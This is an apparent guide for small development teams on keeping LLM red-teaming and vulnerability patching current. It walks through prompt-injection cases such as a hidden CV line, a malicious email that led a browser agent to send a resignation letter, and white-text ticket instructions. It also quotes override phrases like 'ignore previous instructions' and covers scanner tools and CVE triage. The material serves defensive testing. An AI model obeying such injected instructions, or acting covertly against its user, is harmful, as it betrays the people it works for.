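# Keeping LLM red teams and automated security checks current in small development teams, and when to hire a vendor

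## What a small team has to defend

A large language model (LLM) is trained on text and produces text. Software companies build products by surrounding an LLM with ordinary code, such as a chat window, a search function over company documents or a connection to a payment system. If the model's output also triggers actions in other software, such as email, a database or a web browser, the product is an agent. To secure an LLM product, engineers fix defects in the surrounding code, as any software team does. They also test whether carefully worded text can steer the model into harmful output or actions, a problem that no software update reliably removes.

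Many of these products come from small companies with no security department. To represent them, this report uses an invented "example team" of six engineers who run a customer-support agent that reads incoming emails and can issue refunds.

### The parts of the product

The US standards institute NIST (2025) describes a typical design in which an orchestration library connects the model to external data and other applications. The example team's product has these parts and a build pipeline that assembles them.

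A team that uses a hosted model sends text over the internet to the model provider (the company that trained the model) and receives text back. A team that runs its own model downloads the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and must also maintain the machines and serving software. The example team uses a hosted model.

The framework code assembles the prompt (the text sent to the model) and passes the model's output to other software. Teams usually take it from an open-source project such as LangChain, a framework for building agents.

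The document store holds help articles, the refund policy and earlier customer correspondence. When an email arrives, the product looks up relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *AI security testing*, a guide from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), recommends testing this store separately from the model. If a search for one customer retrieves another customer's documents, the access control has failed, even if the model leaves them out of its answer.

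The tools are the functions that the agent can call. Here they look up an order, send a reply and issue a refund.

The build pipeline automatically fetches third-party packages, runs tests and deploys new versions. NIST points out that AI products inherit the weaknesses of the ordinary software supply chain and add third-party models and plugins to it. An attacker who tampers with a package reaches the product without writing to the support address.

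OWASP also ranks the ten main risks to LLM applications. Several entries in the 2026 edition, which SC Media lists in full, correspond to these parts. Supply chain risks concern the framework and the pipeline, vector and embedding weaknesses concern the document store, and improper output handling concerns the code that receives the model's text. Excessive agency, meaning more functions, permissions or autonomy than the task requires, concerns the tools.

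### Attacks, tests and filters

Most attacks on LLM products exploit the fact that the model receives instructions and data together in a single text. That text contains the developer's standing instructions, the customer's question and the retrieved documents.

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do something its rules forbid. Suppose the support agent isn't allowed to write poems. A customer could try to get one by asking it to play a poet who has no rules. NIST lists role-play among the common manual techniques, along with encoding a request or translating it into a less common language.

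Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is direct when the attacker types it into the product. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* gives the example of a user who tells a translation app to ignore its directions and answer "Haha pwned!!". The injection is indirect when the text arrives in a document, web page or tool result. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve the candidate for interview, and the model does so.

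OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, while IBM treats the two as separate techniques. The definitions above follow IBM, although a single message can use both techniques.

Indirect injection matters most to the example team, because anyone can send it an email. OpenAI demonstrated the danger on its own browser agent in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). An automated attacker placed a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, followed its instructions and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.

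Red-teaming means attacking one's own system, by hand or by machine, to find weaknesses before others do. A scanner automates part of this by sending attack prompts to the system and judging the replies. The judge is the part that decides whether an attack succeeded, and it may be a simple rule or another model. A useful rule is easy to write for the refund agent, since a log shows whether the agent called the refund tool. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal.

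A filter, often sold as a guardrail, is a separate detector that blocks suspicious inputs or outputs. A crude one might reject every email containing the words "ignore previous instructions". David C advises against relying on lists of banned phrases, because an attacker can rephrase the instruction in endless ways. Filters built on language models do better, but NIST warns that attackers can fool them too, and that they may fail on the same inputs as the model they protect. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* compares filters to website firewalls and describes them as at best a safety net against known attacks, not a substitute for a secure application.

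### Software flaws and behavioural weaknesses

A software flaw is a defect in the code around the model, and a new version of that code can fix it. Once a flaw is public, it normally receives a CVE entry with a public identifier, and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists it.

NIST's database entry *CVE-2025-68664* describes a flaw in LangChain. The framework converts its internal objects to text for storage and later rebuilds them, using the key "lc" to mark its own objects. Two of its functions did not escape that key in user data, so an attacker could submit data containing the key and LangChain would rebuild it as one of its own objects. The flaw affects versions before 0.3.81 and versions from 1.0.0 up to but not including 1.2.5. A team can find out within minutes whether it has the defective code by checking its version number.

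Having the defective code is not the same as being exposed. A related LangChain flaw, which GitLab's *CVE-2026-44843* (2026) describes, puts an application at risk only if four conditions hold together:

- the application accepts structured input, such as JSON, from untrusted users
- it does not reduce that input to a fixed, harmless form before calling LangChain
- the attacker's nested data survives in LangChain's stored inputs or outputs
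- the application uses one of the affected functions, which later rebuild objects from that data.

If the example team converts each email to plain text before it reaches the framework, the second condition isn't met and the team is probably safe, but it should still upgrade. The affected versions include 0.3.81 and 1.2.5, which fixed the earlier flaw, so a team that patched promptly in December 2025 had to patch again in May 2026.

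A behavioural weakness is a way of misleading the model itself. No version update removes it completely, so it is described by its success rate, which differs between models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both, so the spread is more informative than the ranking.

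Even at a success rate of 0.5% per email, an attacker can improve the odds by sending more emails. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, 100 emails would give a 39% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). At 8.5%, 20 emails would give an 83% chance. Real attempts are not independent, and some scenarios are much easier than others, so these figures illustrate the effect of repetition but do not predict it. Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks because contestants could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. A stranger writing to a support address would first have to work out what tools the agent has.

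Behavioural weaknesses are likely to persist. David C contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database never executes a user's input as a command. An LLM has no equivalent boundary, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the same way. OpenAI also considers the problem unlikely ever to be fully solved, even though it would gain commercially from saying otherwise.

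How often attackers exploit these weaknesses is less certain. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first in OWASP's 2026 list, but it would not make the top ten on recorded incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP attributes this to teams working hard to prevent injection, so that fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if few attackers had tried. The case for concern about the refund tool is stronger. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, and in OWASP's announcement of the list (2026), Michael Bargury of the security vendor Zenity says it is the risk on which expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly.

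An attacker can also combine the two kinds of vulnerability. Cyata, the security firm that published an account of CVE-2025-68664, warns that a single text prompt can trigger it. The Hacker News' *Critical LangChain Core Vulnerability* (2025) covers a similar flaw in LangChain's JavaScript packages, CVE-2025-68665, and quotes a researcher, Porat, on the usual route. A prompt injection makes the model put attacker-controlled data in certain fields of its reply, and the framework then stores and rebuilds that data. Installing the new version closes this route, although the injection remains possible. A team that cannot fix the model therefore has a strong reason to patch the code around it.

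### Who can repair what

The example team can correct its own code, but most of its product comes from other people.

| Where the vulnerability lies | Who can repair it | What the example team can do |
|---|---|---|
| The team's own code | The team | Correct it and release a new version |
| The framework or another open-source package | The package's maintainers | Check exposure and install the fixed version |
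| The software that serves the hosted model | The model provider | Follow the provider's notices |
| The model's behaviour | The model provider, by retraining, and only in part | Measure the success rate, restrict the tools, add filters or change models |

Unlike the other rows, the last row has only a partial repair. Developers can build safeguards into their instructions and input handling, but OWASP notes in its entry on prompt injection that preventing jailbreaks effectively depends on continuing updates to the model's training. OpenAI's work on its browser agent shows how much effort this can take. OpenAI trained a second model to search for injections, trained the agent to resist the ones that worked, and shipped the retrained agent to all users with stronger safeguards around it. The example team cannot retrain a hosted model this way. A team with downloaded weights could try, but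 it would need skills and computing time that six engineers rarely have to spare.

A provider's fix also creates more testing for its customers. NIST cautions that an evaluation measures vulnerability at a particular moment, and that the result may change with new attacks or further training. When the provider replaces the model, last month's success rate applies only to the old one.

The team can control how much harm a misled agent can do. David C endorses the rule that when an LLM processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Under this rule, an agent that has just read a stranger's email should not be free to issue refunds, because the team would not let the stranger issue them.

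### The team's 368 hours

If one of the six engineers spends 8 hours a week on security for 46 weeks of the year, the team has 368 hours a year for it. The 8 hours and 46 weeks are illustrative assumptions, not survey figures. Readers can calculate their own total by multiplying weekly security hours by the number of weeks worked. Half a day a week would give 184 hours, and two engineers with a day a week each would give 736.

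If all six engineers work 40 hours a week for the same 46 weeks, security takes 3.3% of the team's time. Those 368 hours have to cover reading notices, installing and checking updates, writing and running attack tests, red-teaming by hand, and supervising a vendor if the team hires one.

The schedule matters as well as the total time. With one security day a week, a notice published the day after goes unread for six days. During the engineer's six weeks away, nobody reads notices unless a colleague covers.

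### What "current" means

This report measures how current a team's security work is by the number of days from when a flaw or technique becomes public to when the team has checked whether it is exposed and acted on the answer. Teams often describe their security work as up to date without saying how they would know.

The response time for a software flaw runs from the day the maintainers or a public database publish it to the day the team installs the fixed version, otherwise closes the exposure, or records why the flaw does not affect its product. CVE-2025-68664 entered the NVD on 23 December 2025 with the fixed versions already listed. NIST added its own severity score and structured list of affected versions on 13 January 2026, so a team that waited for the completed entry would have lost 21 days. If the example team's engineer returned from holiday on 8 January, found the notice and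 upgraded the same day, the team's response time would be 16 days.

The time a team takes to respond to an attack technique is measured from when somebody publishes a description that others could reproduce, and identifying that point often takes judgement. Checking means running the technique against the team's own product. OWASP's testing guide advises using the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as in production, and repeating each test because the same input can produce different outputs. Acting means changing something, such as a permission, a filter or the choice of model, or recording that the team accepts the remaining success rate and why. Even if the technique never succeeds in testing, the team needs to check again when somebody publishes a new variant, and its response time is then measured from that publication.

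## Tracking security notices and deciding what to patch

The fixed routine for handling software flaws is to list the product's components and their versions, subscribe to notices about them, match each notice to the list, rank the matches, install the fixes and confirm that they took effect. A team that already does this for a web application can extend it to an LLM product. The routine became harder in 2026 because the number of notices rose steeply and the NVD, which many matching tools depend on, stopped trying to analyse all of them.

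### Listing the components

The list has to include more than the packages the engineers chose. LangChain installs other packages, those install more, and a flaw in any of them may affect the product. Most of the list already exists if the package manager writes a lockfile, which records the exact version of every installed package. The engineer adds what the lockfile leaves out, such as the operating-system image, the document store, the tools in the build pipeline, and the name and version of the hosted model. A software bill of materials is the same list in a standard format, and free tools can generate one.

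Each entry needs a note on whether outsiders' text or requests can reach the component. In the example team's product, a stranger's email passes through the mail parser, the framework and the document search before reaching the model, but nobody outside can send anything to the team's code formatter. The team writes each note once, updates it when the design changes, and uses it every time it ranks a notice.

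### What the NVD adds to a notice

The non-profit MITRE runs the CVE program, and more than 530 authorised organisations can issue identifiers, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI 'vulnpocalypse'* (2026). They include large vendors and GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code. A new record contains a description, the vendor and the affected code. It usually appears in the NVD within an hour, as NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* explains. NIST's analysts may then "enrich" it with four things:

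- tags that sort the links in the record
- a standard code for the type of weakness
- a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)
- a machine-readable statement of the affected products and versions, called a CPE statement.

The CPE statement matters most to a small team, because some tools use it to decide whether to raise an alert.

Until April 2026, NIST aimed to enrich every CVE. Since 15 April it has prioritised three groups: flaws listed in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps; flaws in software the federal government uses; and flaws in "critical software" as defined by a 2021 executive order. NIST aims to enrich those in the first group within one business day of their listing in the catalogue.

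All other new CVEs still enter the database, but NIST sets no date for enriching them. It first called this status "Not Scheduled", as quoted in Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026). NIST (2026) now labels such entries "Lowest Priority - not scheduled for immediate enrichment". It also moved the unenriched backlog from before 1 March 2026 into the "Not Scheduled" category. Anyone can email NIST to request enrichment of a particular CVE, and NIST will schedule it as resources allow.

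NIST also no longer routinely adds its own severity score if the organisation that submitted the CVE has supplied one. The example team may therefore have only the software vendor's score. When a submitter later changes a record, NIST reanalyses it only if it knows the change materially affects the information NIST added.

### Whether LLM components meet the criteria

A flaw in an LLM component qualifies automatically once CISA lists it as exploited. Before that, the team has to rely on the other two criteria. It can't easily find out which packages federal agencies run, but it can check whether the component counts as critical software. Software counts as critical if it, or a component it directly depends on, has at least one of several attributes, including elevated privileges, direct or privileged access to networking or computing resources, and control over access to data.

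| Component | How the definition applies | What the team should assume |
|---|---|---|
| Framework, such as LangChain | It runs inside the product with the product's own permissions, so the answer depends on what the product may do | No enrichment |
| Model server, the software that runs downloaded weights | It directly uses processors and the network | Possible enrichment, at an unknown date |
| Gateway, a service that routes requests to several model providers | It holds the providers' access keys and controls which application reaches which model | Possible enrichment, at an unknown date |

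These are interpretations of the text, and NIST's analysts may read it more narrowly. Taken literally, the criterion of access to networking or computing resources would cover almost any server software, which can't be the intention of a rule meant to reduce the workload. A team can check how NIST applies the rule by looking up the latest few CVEs for each of its components and noting their status in the NVD.

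Tools that rely on CPE statements may also generate no alert for a critical CVE that NIST has not enriched, according to a warning quoted in Security Magazine. The example team can avoid much of this problem by subscribing to the maintainers' security advisories on GitHub and the open-source database OSV. Both identify a flaw by package name and version range, so a dependency scanner such as GitHub's Dependabot or the Python tool pip-audit can compare them directly with the lockfile. The team also needs the model provider's notices, since a flaw inside a hosted service may never receive a CVE.

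### How many notices there are

NIST attributes the new policy to a 263% rise in submissions between 2020 and 2025. Its analysts enriched nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. But Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a dataset built from the CVE Program's records, contains 47,801 CVEs published in 2025, so the backlog probably grew by around 5,800. Harold Booth of NIST told a conference in April that "our ability to keep up is just not there", as Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports.

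Growth then exceeded the forecasts. At the start of 2026, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) expected more than 50,000 CVEs that year and considered 70,000 to 100,000 possible, according to Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026). By June, FIRST expected about 66,000. The total had passed 100,000 by 18 November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*), and the monthly counts in Epoch AI's dataset add up to 100,928 by 21 November. October alone had 17,004, four times as many as October 2025. The mid-year *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (jgamblin, 2026) had projected 5,784 for that month.

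Much of the increase comes from AI tools that search code for flaws. Mozilla's engineers, for example, used Anthropic's models to find and fix 271 bugs for a single Firefox release, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). The total has also risen because GitHub and the security firm VulnCheck have been adding records for old flaws, which creates no new danger.

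None of these totals shows how many CVEs concern LLM software. Epoch AI divides its records by severity and reporting organisation, but not by type of product, and gives separate counts for 21 large vendors and open-source projects. A count of CVEs in AI software would also miss flaws in hosted services. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) reports that Google's threat researchers found large cloud providers routinely repair flaws in production without requesting a CVE. The team can get a more useful number by running a dependency scanner on its own lockfile for a month and counting the alerts.

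Attackers use very few of these flaws. Google's researchers saw attackers exploit 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026. CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* reports that VulnCheck found 422 exploited flaws among more than 40,000 published in 2025, about 1%. Google's researchers counted only 127 for 2025, less than a third of VulnCheck's figure, so the count depends heavily on who is monitoring and how.

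The trend in exploited flaws is also unclear. Google's average rose from 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month in the first eight months of 2026. But CISA's catalogue showed no rise by late July, according to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026). In June FIRST advised teams that patch live systems to expect a steady load for the rest of the year, and teams that maintain code to expect roughly double the work. The example team does both. When FIRST gave that advice, it expected a third fewer CVEs than the year has already produced. For a small team, the safest inference is that the work of reading notices will grow faster than urgent patching, because someone has to look at a notice before dismissing it.

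### How soon attacks follow

Attackers have exploited flaws in some LLM software within a day of disclosure. One example is Langflow, an open-source visual tool for building agents. In March 2026, its maintainers disclosed CVE-2026-33017, which lets anyone who can reach a Langflow server run code on it with one web request and no password. Attackers exploited it within 20 hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hackers Exploit Critical Langflow Bug in Just 20 Hours*. Nobody had published a working exploit by then, so the attackers worked from the advisory's description.

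A month later, attackers targeted LMDeploy, a toolkit for serving downloaded models. Its image-loading function fetched any address a user supplied, including addresses inside the operator's own network, so anyone able to submit an image link could make the server request data that outsiders can't normally see. The security firm Sysdig recorded the first attempt on a honeypot, a decoy system set up to attract attackers, 12 hours and 31 minutes after the advisory, according to Chizhik (2026), in *LMDeploy CVE-2026-33626*. In under eight minutes, the attacker used the flaw to probe two databases and the cloud provider's metadata service, which can hand out access credentials.

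Both cases come from Sysdig, which sells tools for detecting such attacks, and cases this fast attract more coverage than slow ones. An attempt on a decoy shows that somebody was searching the internet for the flaw, but not that any particular company would have been attacked that day. Still, an adviser at the security firm Recorded Future told Bloomberg that the average time to exploitation had fallen from 72 hours in 2025 to 24 hours in 2026.

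AI may be part of the reason. Kelli Vanderlee, an analyst at Google, thinks attackers may find it easier to have LLMs compare patched and unpatched versions of software than to search for unknown flaws, according to *Google* (Greig, 2026), a news report on the company's findings. If she is right, publishing a fix also gives attackers much of the information they need to exploit the flaw.

A team with one security day a week will find these times hard to meet. If notices arrive at random and the engineer reads them once every 168 hours, the chance of reading a given notice within 20 hours is 12% (20 ÷ 168). Reading them at nine o'clock every weekday raises the chance to 60% (100 ÷ 168), since each of the five readings covers the preceding 20 hours. The total reading time stays about the same, so the example team should read notices every weekday and keep the longer jobs for the security day.

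### Four ways to rank

After matching, the team has a list of notices about software it really uses, and needs an order in which to deal with them.

**Severity scores** are the most familiar way to decide what to patch. A CVSS score describes how bad a flaw could be, with 7.0 to 8.9 counting as high and 9.0 upwards as critical. Patching all high and critical flaws first doesn't narrow the list enough, because they make up 51% of the CVEs published in 2026 in Epoch AI's dataset. The score is also a poor guide to how soon attackers will use a flaw. The LMDeploy flaw scored 7.5 (The Hacker News, 2026), which ranks it below more than 10,000 critical flaws from the same year. Yet attackers tried to exploit it sooner after disclosure than they did the Langflow flaw, which scored 9.3.

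Filtering by **known exploitation** removes far more flaws. CISA lists a flaw in its KEV catalogue when it has evidence of attacks, and the catalogue is free to check. A listing can come too late, however. *Critical Langflow Flaw* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that CISA added the Langflow flaw on 25 March, eight days after disclosure. A team that waited for the listing would have been open to attack during that time. A listing is a good reason to patch a flaw sooner, but the lack of one doesn't show that a newly disclosed flaw is safe to leave.

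**Predicted exploitation** is meant to fill that gap. FIRST publishes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that somebody will exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days. Its statistical model is trained on past exploitation, and the estimate changes as evidence such as public exploit code appears. EPSS is useful for ranking a backlog of older notices. It should be weakest in a flaw's first hours, when little of that evidence exists, and the Langflow attackers struck before exploit code was public. The estimate is also the same for every user of the software, whether or not outsiders can reach their copy.

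**Exposure** is the factor that only the team can judge. A Langflow server that accepts requests from the internet needs attention the same day, while one that runs on an engineer's laptop behind a firewall can usually wait. The team can quickly check a component's exposure in the notes on the component list.

CISA combined exposure with three facts about the flaw in a directive to federal agencies in June 2026. The directive doesn't bind private companies, but CISA (2026) recommends the approach to any organisation. It asks four yes-or-no questions. Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue? Can untrusted people reach the affected system over a public network? Can an attacker reliably automate the attack from start to finish? Does a successful attack give total control of the software or disclose everything on the system? CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out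 the resulting deadlines, rearranged here:

| Publicly exposed | Automatable | Impact | Deadline if not in the catalogue | Deadline if in the catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| No | No | Total | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days, and check for a break-in |
| Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
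| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days, and check for a break-in |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days, and check for a break-in |

The team can answer the first question from the catalogue and the second from the notes on the component list. It has to judge automation and impact from the advisory.

The table is a good default for the example team, mainly because it lets them delay some patches. A flaw in the code formatter can wait until the next upgrade, even with a score of 9.8, as long as it isn't in the catalogue and an attacker can't automate exploiting it.

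The deadlines for the most urgent flaws look too long. A team with an exposed Langflow server would have had three days to patch it, but the first attacks came within one. Attackers tried the LMDeploy flaw within half a day, yet if the team judges its impact as partial, the deadline before any catalogue listing is 14 days. The example team should therefore aim to patch within one working day when a flaw is exposed and automatable, whatever its impact. If it can't install the fix in that time, it can switch off the affected feature or block outside access until it does.

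Many organisations miss much looser targets. According to Verizon's annual breach report, as cited by the security vendor Tenable, organisations fully fixed only 26% of catalogue flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before.

### Patching and confirming

Handling an urgent patch takes longer than installing it. An engineer might spend half an hour reading the advisory and checking whether the product is exposed, an hour updating the package and repairing whatever the new version breaks, an hour testing the product, and half an hour deploying and checking the update. The calculation below uses this total of three hours. A patch that requires a new major version of the framework can easily take longer.

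To confirm a patch, the engineer should check the version of each running copy and then record the date, which ends the response time defined earlier. VPN Central's *Critical Langflow flaw was exploited within 20 hours* reports that Langflow 1.8.1 and earlier contain the flaw and that 1.9.0 fixes it. A team may have 1.9.0 in its lockfile while the live server still runs an image built last month or a forgotten demo server runs 1.7.

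Installing a fix doesn't remove an attacker who is already inside, which is why some of CISA's deadlines come with an order to investigate. If an exposed flaw stayed unpatched after attacks began, the example team should check the refund log and the server's outgoing connections for that period. It should also replace any access keys that the vulnerable component could read.

### Automatic updates and AI assistance

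A team can save hours by letting software install updates. Tools such as Dependabot and Renovate check for new versions, propose the change in the team's code and run its tests. They can also merge the change if the tests pass, which is sensible for a component with good tests and no access to money or customer data.

An automatic update can break the product in a way the tests miss, or install a release that an attacker has tampered with. Many teams guard against tampering by waiting several days before they accept any new version, so that others can discover the problem first. That delay would be dangerous for a fix like Langflow's. The example team can therefore let routine releases install automatically after a week, but send security fixes for exposed components to an engineer at once. Update tools that can change the code are also attractive targets, so they should have only the access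 they need.

How often automatic updates fail depends heavily on a team's tests, so an average from other companies would be of little use. The example team can instead count its own automatic updates and how many it later had to reverse. Framework updates need particular care because a new version may assemble the prompt differently and change how the model behaves without failing any ordinary test.

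An LLM can read a security notice, search the code for the affected function and draft an opinion on whether the product is exposed. It can also write a patch for the team's own code. Mozilla's 271 fixes show that this can work at scale, but Mozilla has specialist engineers and an established testing system to check the results. Elsewhere, checking has become the bottleneck. FIRST's researchers think AI can uncover more flaws than people can verify and patch. Cybersecurity Dive describes developers struggling with large numbers of reports, some completely inaccurate.

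These accounts show that AI tools produce both real and false findings, but they include no figures on how often an AI assistant wrongly dismisses a notice. A small team should worry about that error most, because a false alarm wastes only ten minutes, while a wrong dismissal leaves a vulnerability that nobody is looking for.

If an assistant dismisses ten of the example team's fifteen weekly notices and the engineer doesn't read those ten, the team saves 77 hours over 46 weeks. If 1% of the dismissals are wrong, the team also overlooks four or five relevant flaws a year. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, the team would need to check about 300 dismissals by hand and find no errors, which would take 30 weeks at ten a week.

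A more modest use of AI is safer. An ordinary dependency scanner can reliably compare version numbers without a language model, as long as the published version ranges are right. The LLM can then summarise the matching notices and point to the relevant code, while the engineer makes every decision to dismiss a flaw in an exposed component.

### What the work costs in hours

The example team receives fifteen relevant notices a week, meaning notices that match a component on its list. Each takes 10 minutes to read, check for exposure and rank. Over the engineer's 46 working weeks this comes to 115 hours (15 × 10 × 46 ÷ 60). The team also installs two urgent patches a month at three hours each, which adds 72 hours a year. The total is 187 of its 368 security hours, or 51%. All of these inputs are assumptions, and readers can replace them with their own:

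yearly hours = (notices a week × minutes each × weeks worked ÷ 60) + (urgent patches a month × hours each × 12)

Two urgent patches a month amount to about 3% of the notices, well above the share of flaws that Google or VulnCheck saw attackers use. The figure is deliberately higher because the team has to act on exposed flaws before it knows whether anyone will attack them. The 115 hours exclude the six weeks when the engineer is away. About 90 notices arrive in that time, and reading them would take a colleague another 15 hours.

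After those 187 hours, the team has 181 left for testing the model's behaviour and everything else. If the notices double, reading them takes another 115 hours and leaves only 66. If urgent patches double too, the total reaches 374 hours, more than the team has. A doubling is plausible because the number of CVEs published each month quadrupled in a year. But nobody can tell how much of that growth will affect the packages this team uses.

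Each additional weekly notice adds 7.7 hours of reading a year. If the engineer can use the notes on the component list to dismiss ten of the fifteen weekly notices in two minutes each, the yearly reading time falls from 115 hours to 54. Removing a package the product doesn't need saves more time per notice, because the engineer no longer receives notices about it.

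## Building automated checks and reading their results

The example team can check for a known software flaw by looking at a version number. To measure a behavioural weakness, the team has to attack its own product many times and count the successes. A scanner makes this easy enough to do every night, but its report can be misleading because the scan may be too small to reveal a rare weakness, or the judge may misclassify the replies.

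### How a scanner works

Most scanners consist of paired components, one that produces attack prompts and one that decides from the reply whether the attack succeeded (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024, *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*).

The engineer first chooses an attack. It can come from a fixed set written in advance (a static test), or a second model can write it during the scan. Public collections mostly contain general attacks, so OWASP advises tailoring them to the product. In one of its examples, a support ticket contains instructions in white text on a white background for the agent to look up the main database password and put it in the answer. The example team's version would ask for a refund on an order that doesn't qualify.

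The scanner then sends the attack to the whole application. An indirect injection should arrive as an email in a test mailbox, so that it passes through the mail parser, the filters and the framework before it reaches the model. The team may have to build a testing interface for this. To test the document store, the engineer imports a poisoned help article in the normal way, checks whether a realistic question retrieves it, and then checks whether the model follows its instructions. The payment system behind the agent must be a dummy, or a successful test will pay out real money.

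Next, the scanner collects the reply and the log of tool calls, then repeats the attack several times. The open-source scanner garak generates ten replies per prompt by default, according to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*.

The judge decides whether each attempt succeeded. For the refund attack, a rule can search the log for a call to the refund tool with the order number from the malicious email. Other failures, such as a false promise to a customer, don't produce a tool call to search for, so a language model or a person has to read the reply.

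Finally, the scanner reports the attack success rate. Before reading it, the engineer should check how many replies the scanner evaluated. Garak's *Reporting* explains that the tool leaves unusable replies out of the calculation. If the connection to the product breaks, the result can be zero out of zero, which a hurried reader could mistake for a clean scan.

The team also needs some tests without attacks. garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* describes an experimental feature that first checks whether the model shows the unwanted behaviour without an attack. If the support agent refunds any order when asked politely, hidden text isn't what causes the refunds. OWASP also recommends testing harmless inputs, because a filter that blocked every email would reduce the attack success rate to zero but leave customers without answers.

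### Three open-source tools

The best-known free tools suit different kinds of work. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) took these release dates from GitHub on 9 November 2026:

| Tool | Built for | Latest release |
|---|---|---|
| garak | Scanning a model or system for many known weaknesses | 0.17.1, 16 October 2026 |
| PyRIT | Scripting attacks, including long conversations, in Python | 1.1.0, 4 September 2026 |
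| promptfoo | Testing the quality and security of an LLM application in its build pipeline | 0.125.1, 25 October 2026 |

An engineer runs garak from the command line. By default, it tries all its attack families, including some meant to make a model produce slurs, write malware or repeat its training data. Few of these matter to a refund agent, so the team should select the relevant families and add its own attacks. A connector lets garak send prompts to any web interface that returns text or JSON, so it can test a product as well as a bare model.

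PyRIT, from Microsoft's AI red team, is presented by Munoz and Minnich (2024) as a framework for red teamers who investigate new risks and look for new jailbreaks. According to Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner*, each scan combines a scenario (the attacks, data and scoring), a target and a configuration that connects them. The target can be a custom web address. PyRIT can also run conversations in which an attacking model adapts to each reply, which is useful for testing a chatbot that withstands a single message but fails after several.

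Promptfoo combines security attacks with ordinary quality tests and fits most easily into a small team's existing work. OpenAI now owns it, and the free edition covers up to 10,000 probes a month. If every attempt counts as a probe, a nightly scan of 300 attempts would use about 9,000 a month.

Agent Security Index compares published facts about these tools and has no laboratory results, so it doesn't show which finds the most weaknesses. Brokman and colleagues recommend customisable tools for companies with a single product, like the example team. The team could sensibly start with promptfoo for frequent checks and garak before a release. PyRIT can wait until an engineer has time to write multi-turn attacks.

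The team should pin the version of whichever tool it uses and record that version with each result. An update may change the attacks or the judge, which could change the attack success rate even if the product has stayed the same.

### When to run the checks

A full scan takes too long to run on every code change, while an annual one would miss most changes. OWASP advises running the tests regularly, and at least before deployment. The example team could divide them like this:

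| When | What to run | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| On each code change | Direct requests to the refund function, and twenty serious attacks once each | About 30 |
| Each night | Thirty attacks, ten times each | 300 |
| Before a release | All attacks, including long conversations and poisoned documents, plus ordinary emails | 1,000 or more |

The direct requests bypass the model. A test script calls the refund function with an amount above the limit or with another customer's order, and the function should reject the call. OWASP recommends testing tools this way because an injection can override a control that exists only in the model's instructions. The function returns the same result for the same call, so a failure is always a good reason to stop.

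If each attempt takes five seconds and the scanner makes them one at a time, the nightly scan takes 25 minutes and 1,000 attempts take 83 minutes. An agent that makes several tool calls per email will be slower. Long conversations belong in the release scan because they take the most time and short tests can't replace them. OWASP warns that safety rules that hold on the first turn may fail by the tenth.

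The team should also run the full scan when the model provider changes the hosted model, since there will be no code change to trigger it. Passing the same tests every month becomes less reassuring as attackers adopt new methods.

### How many attempts are enough

Suppose an attack succeeds in 1% of independent attempts. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is 0.99ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one success, that figure must be no higher than 0.05:

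n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) = 298.1

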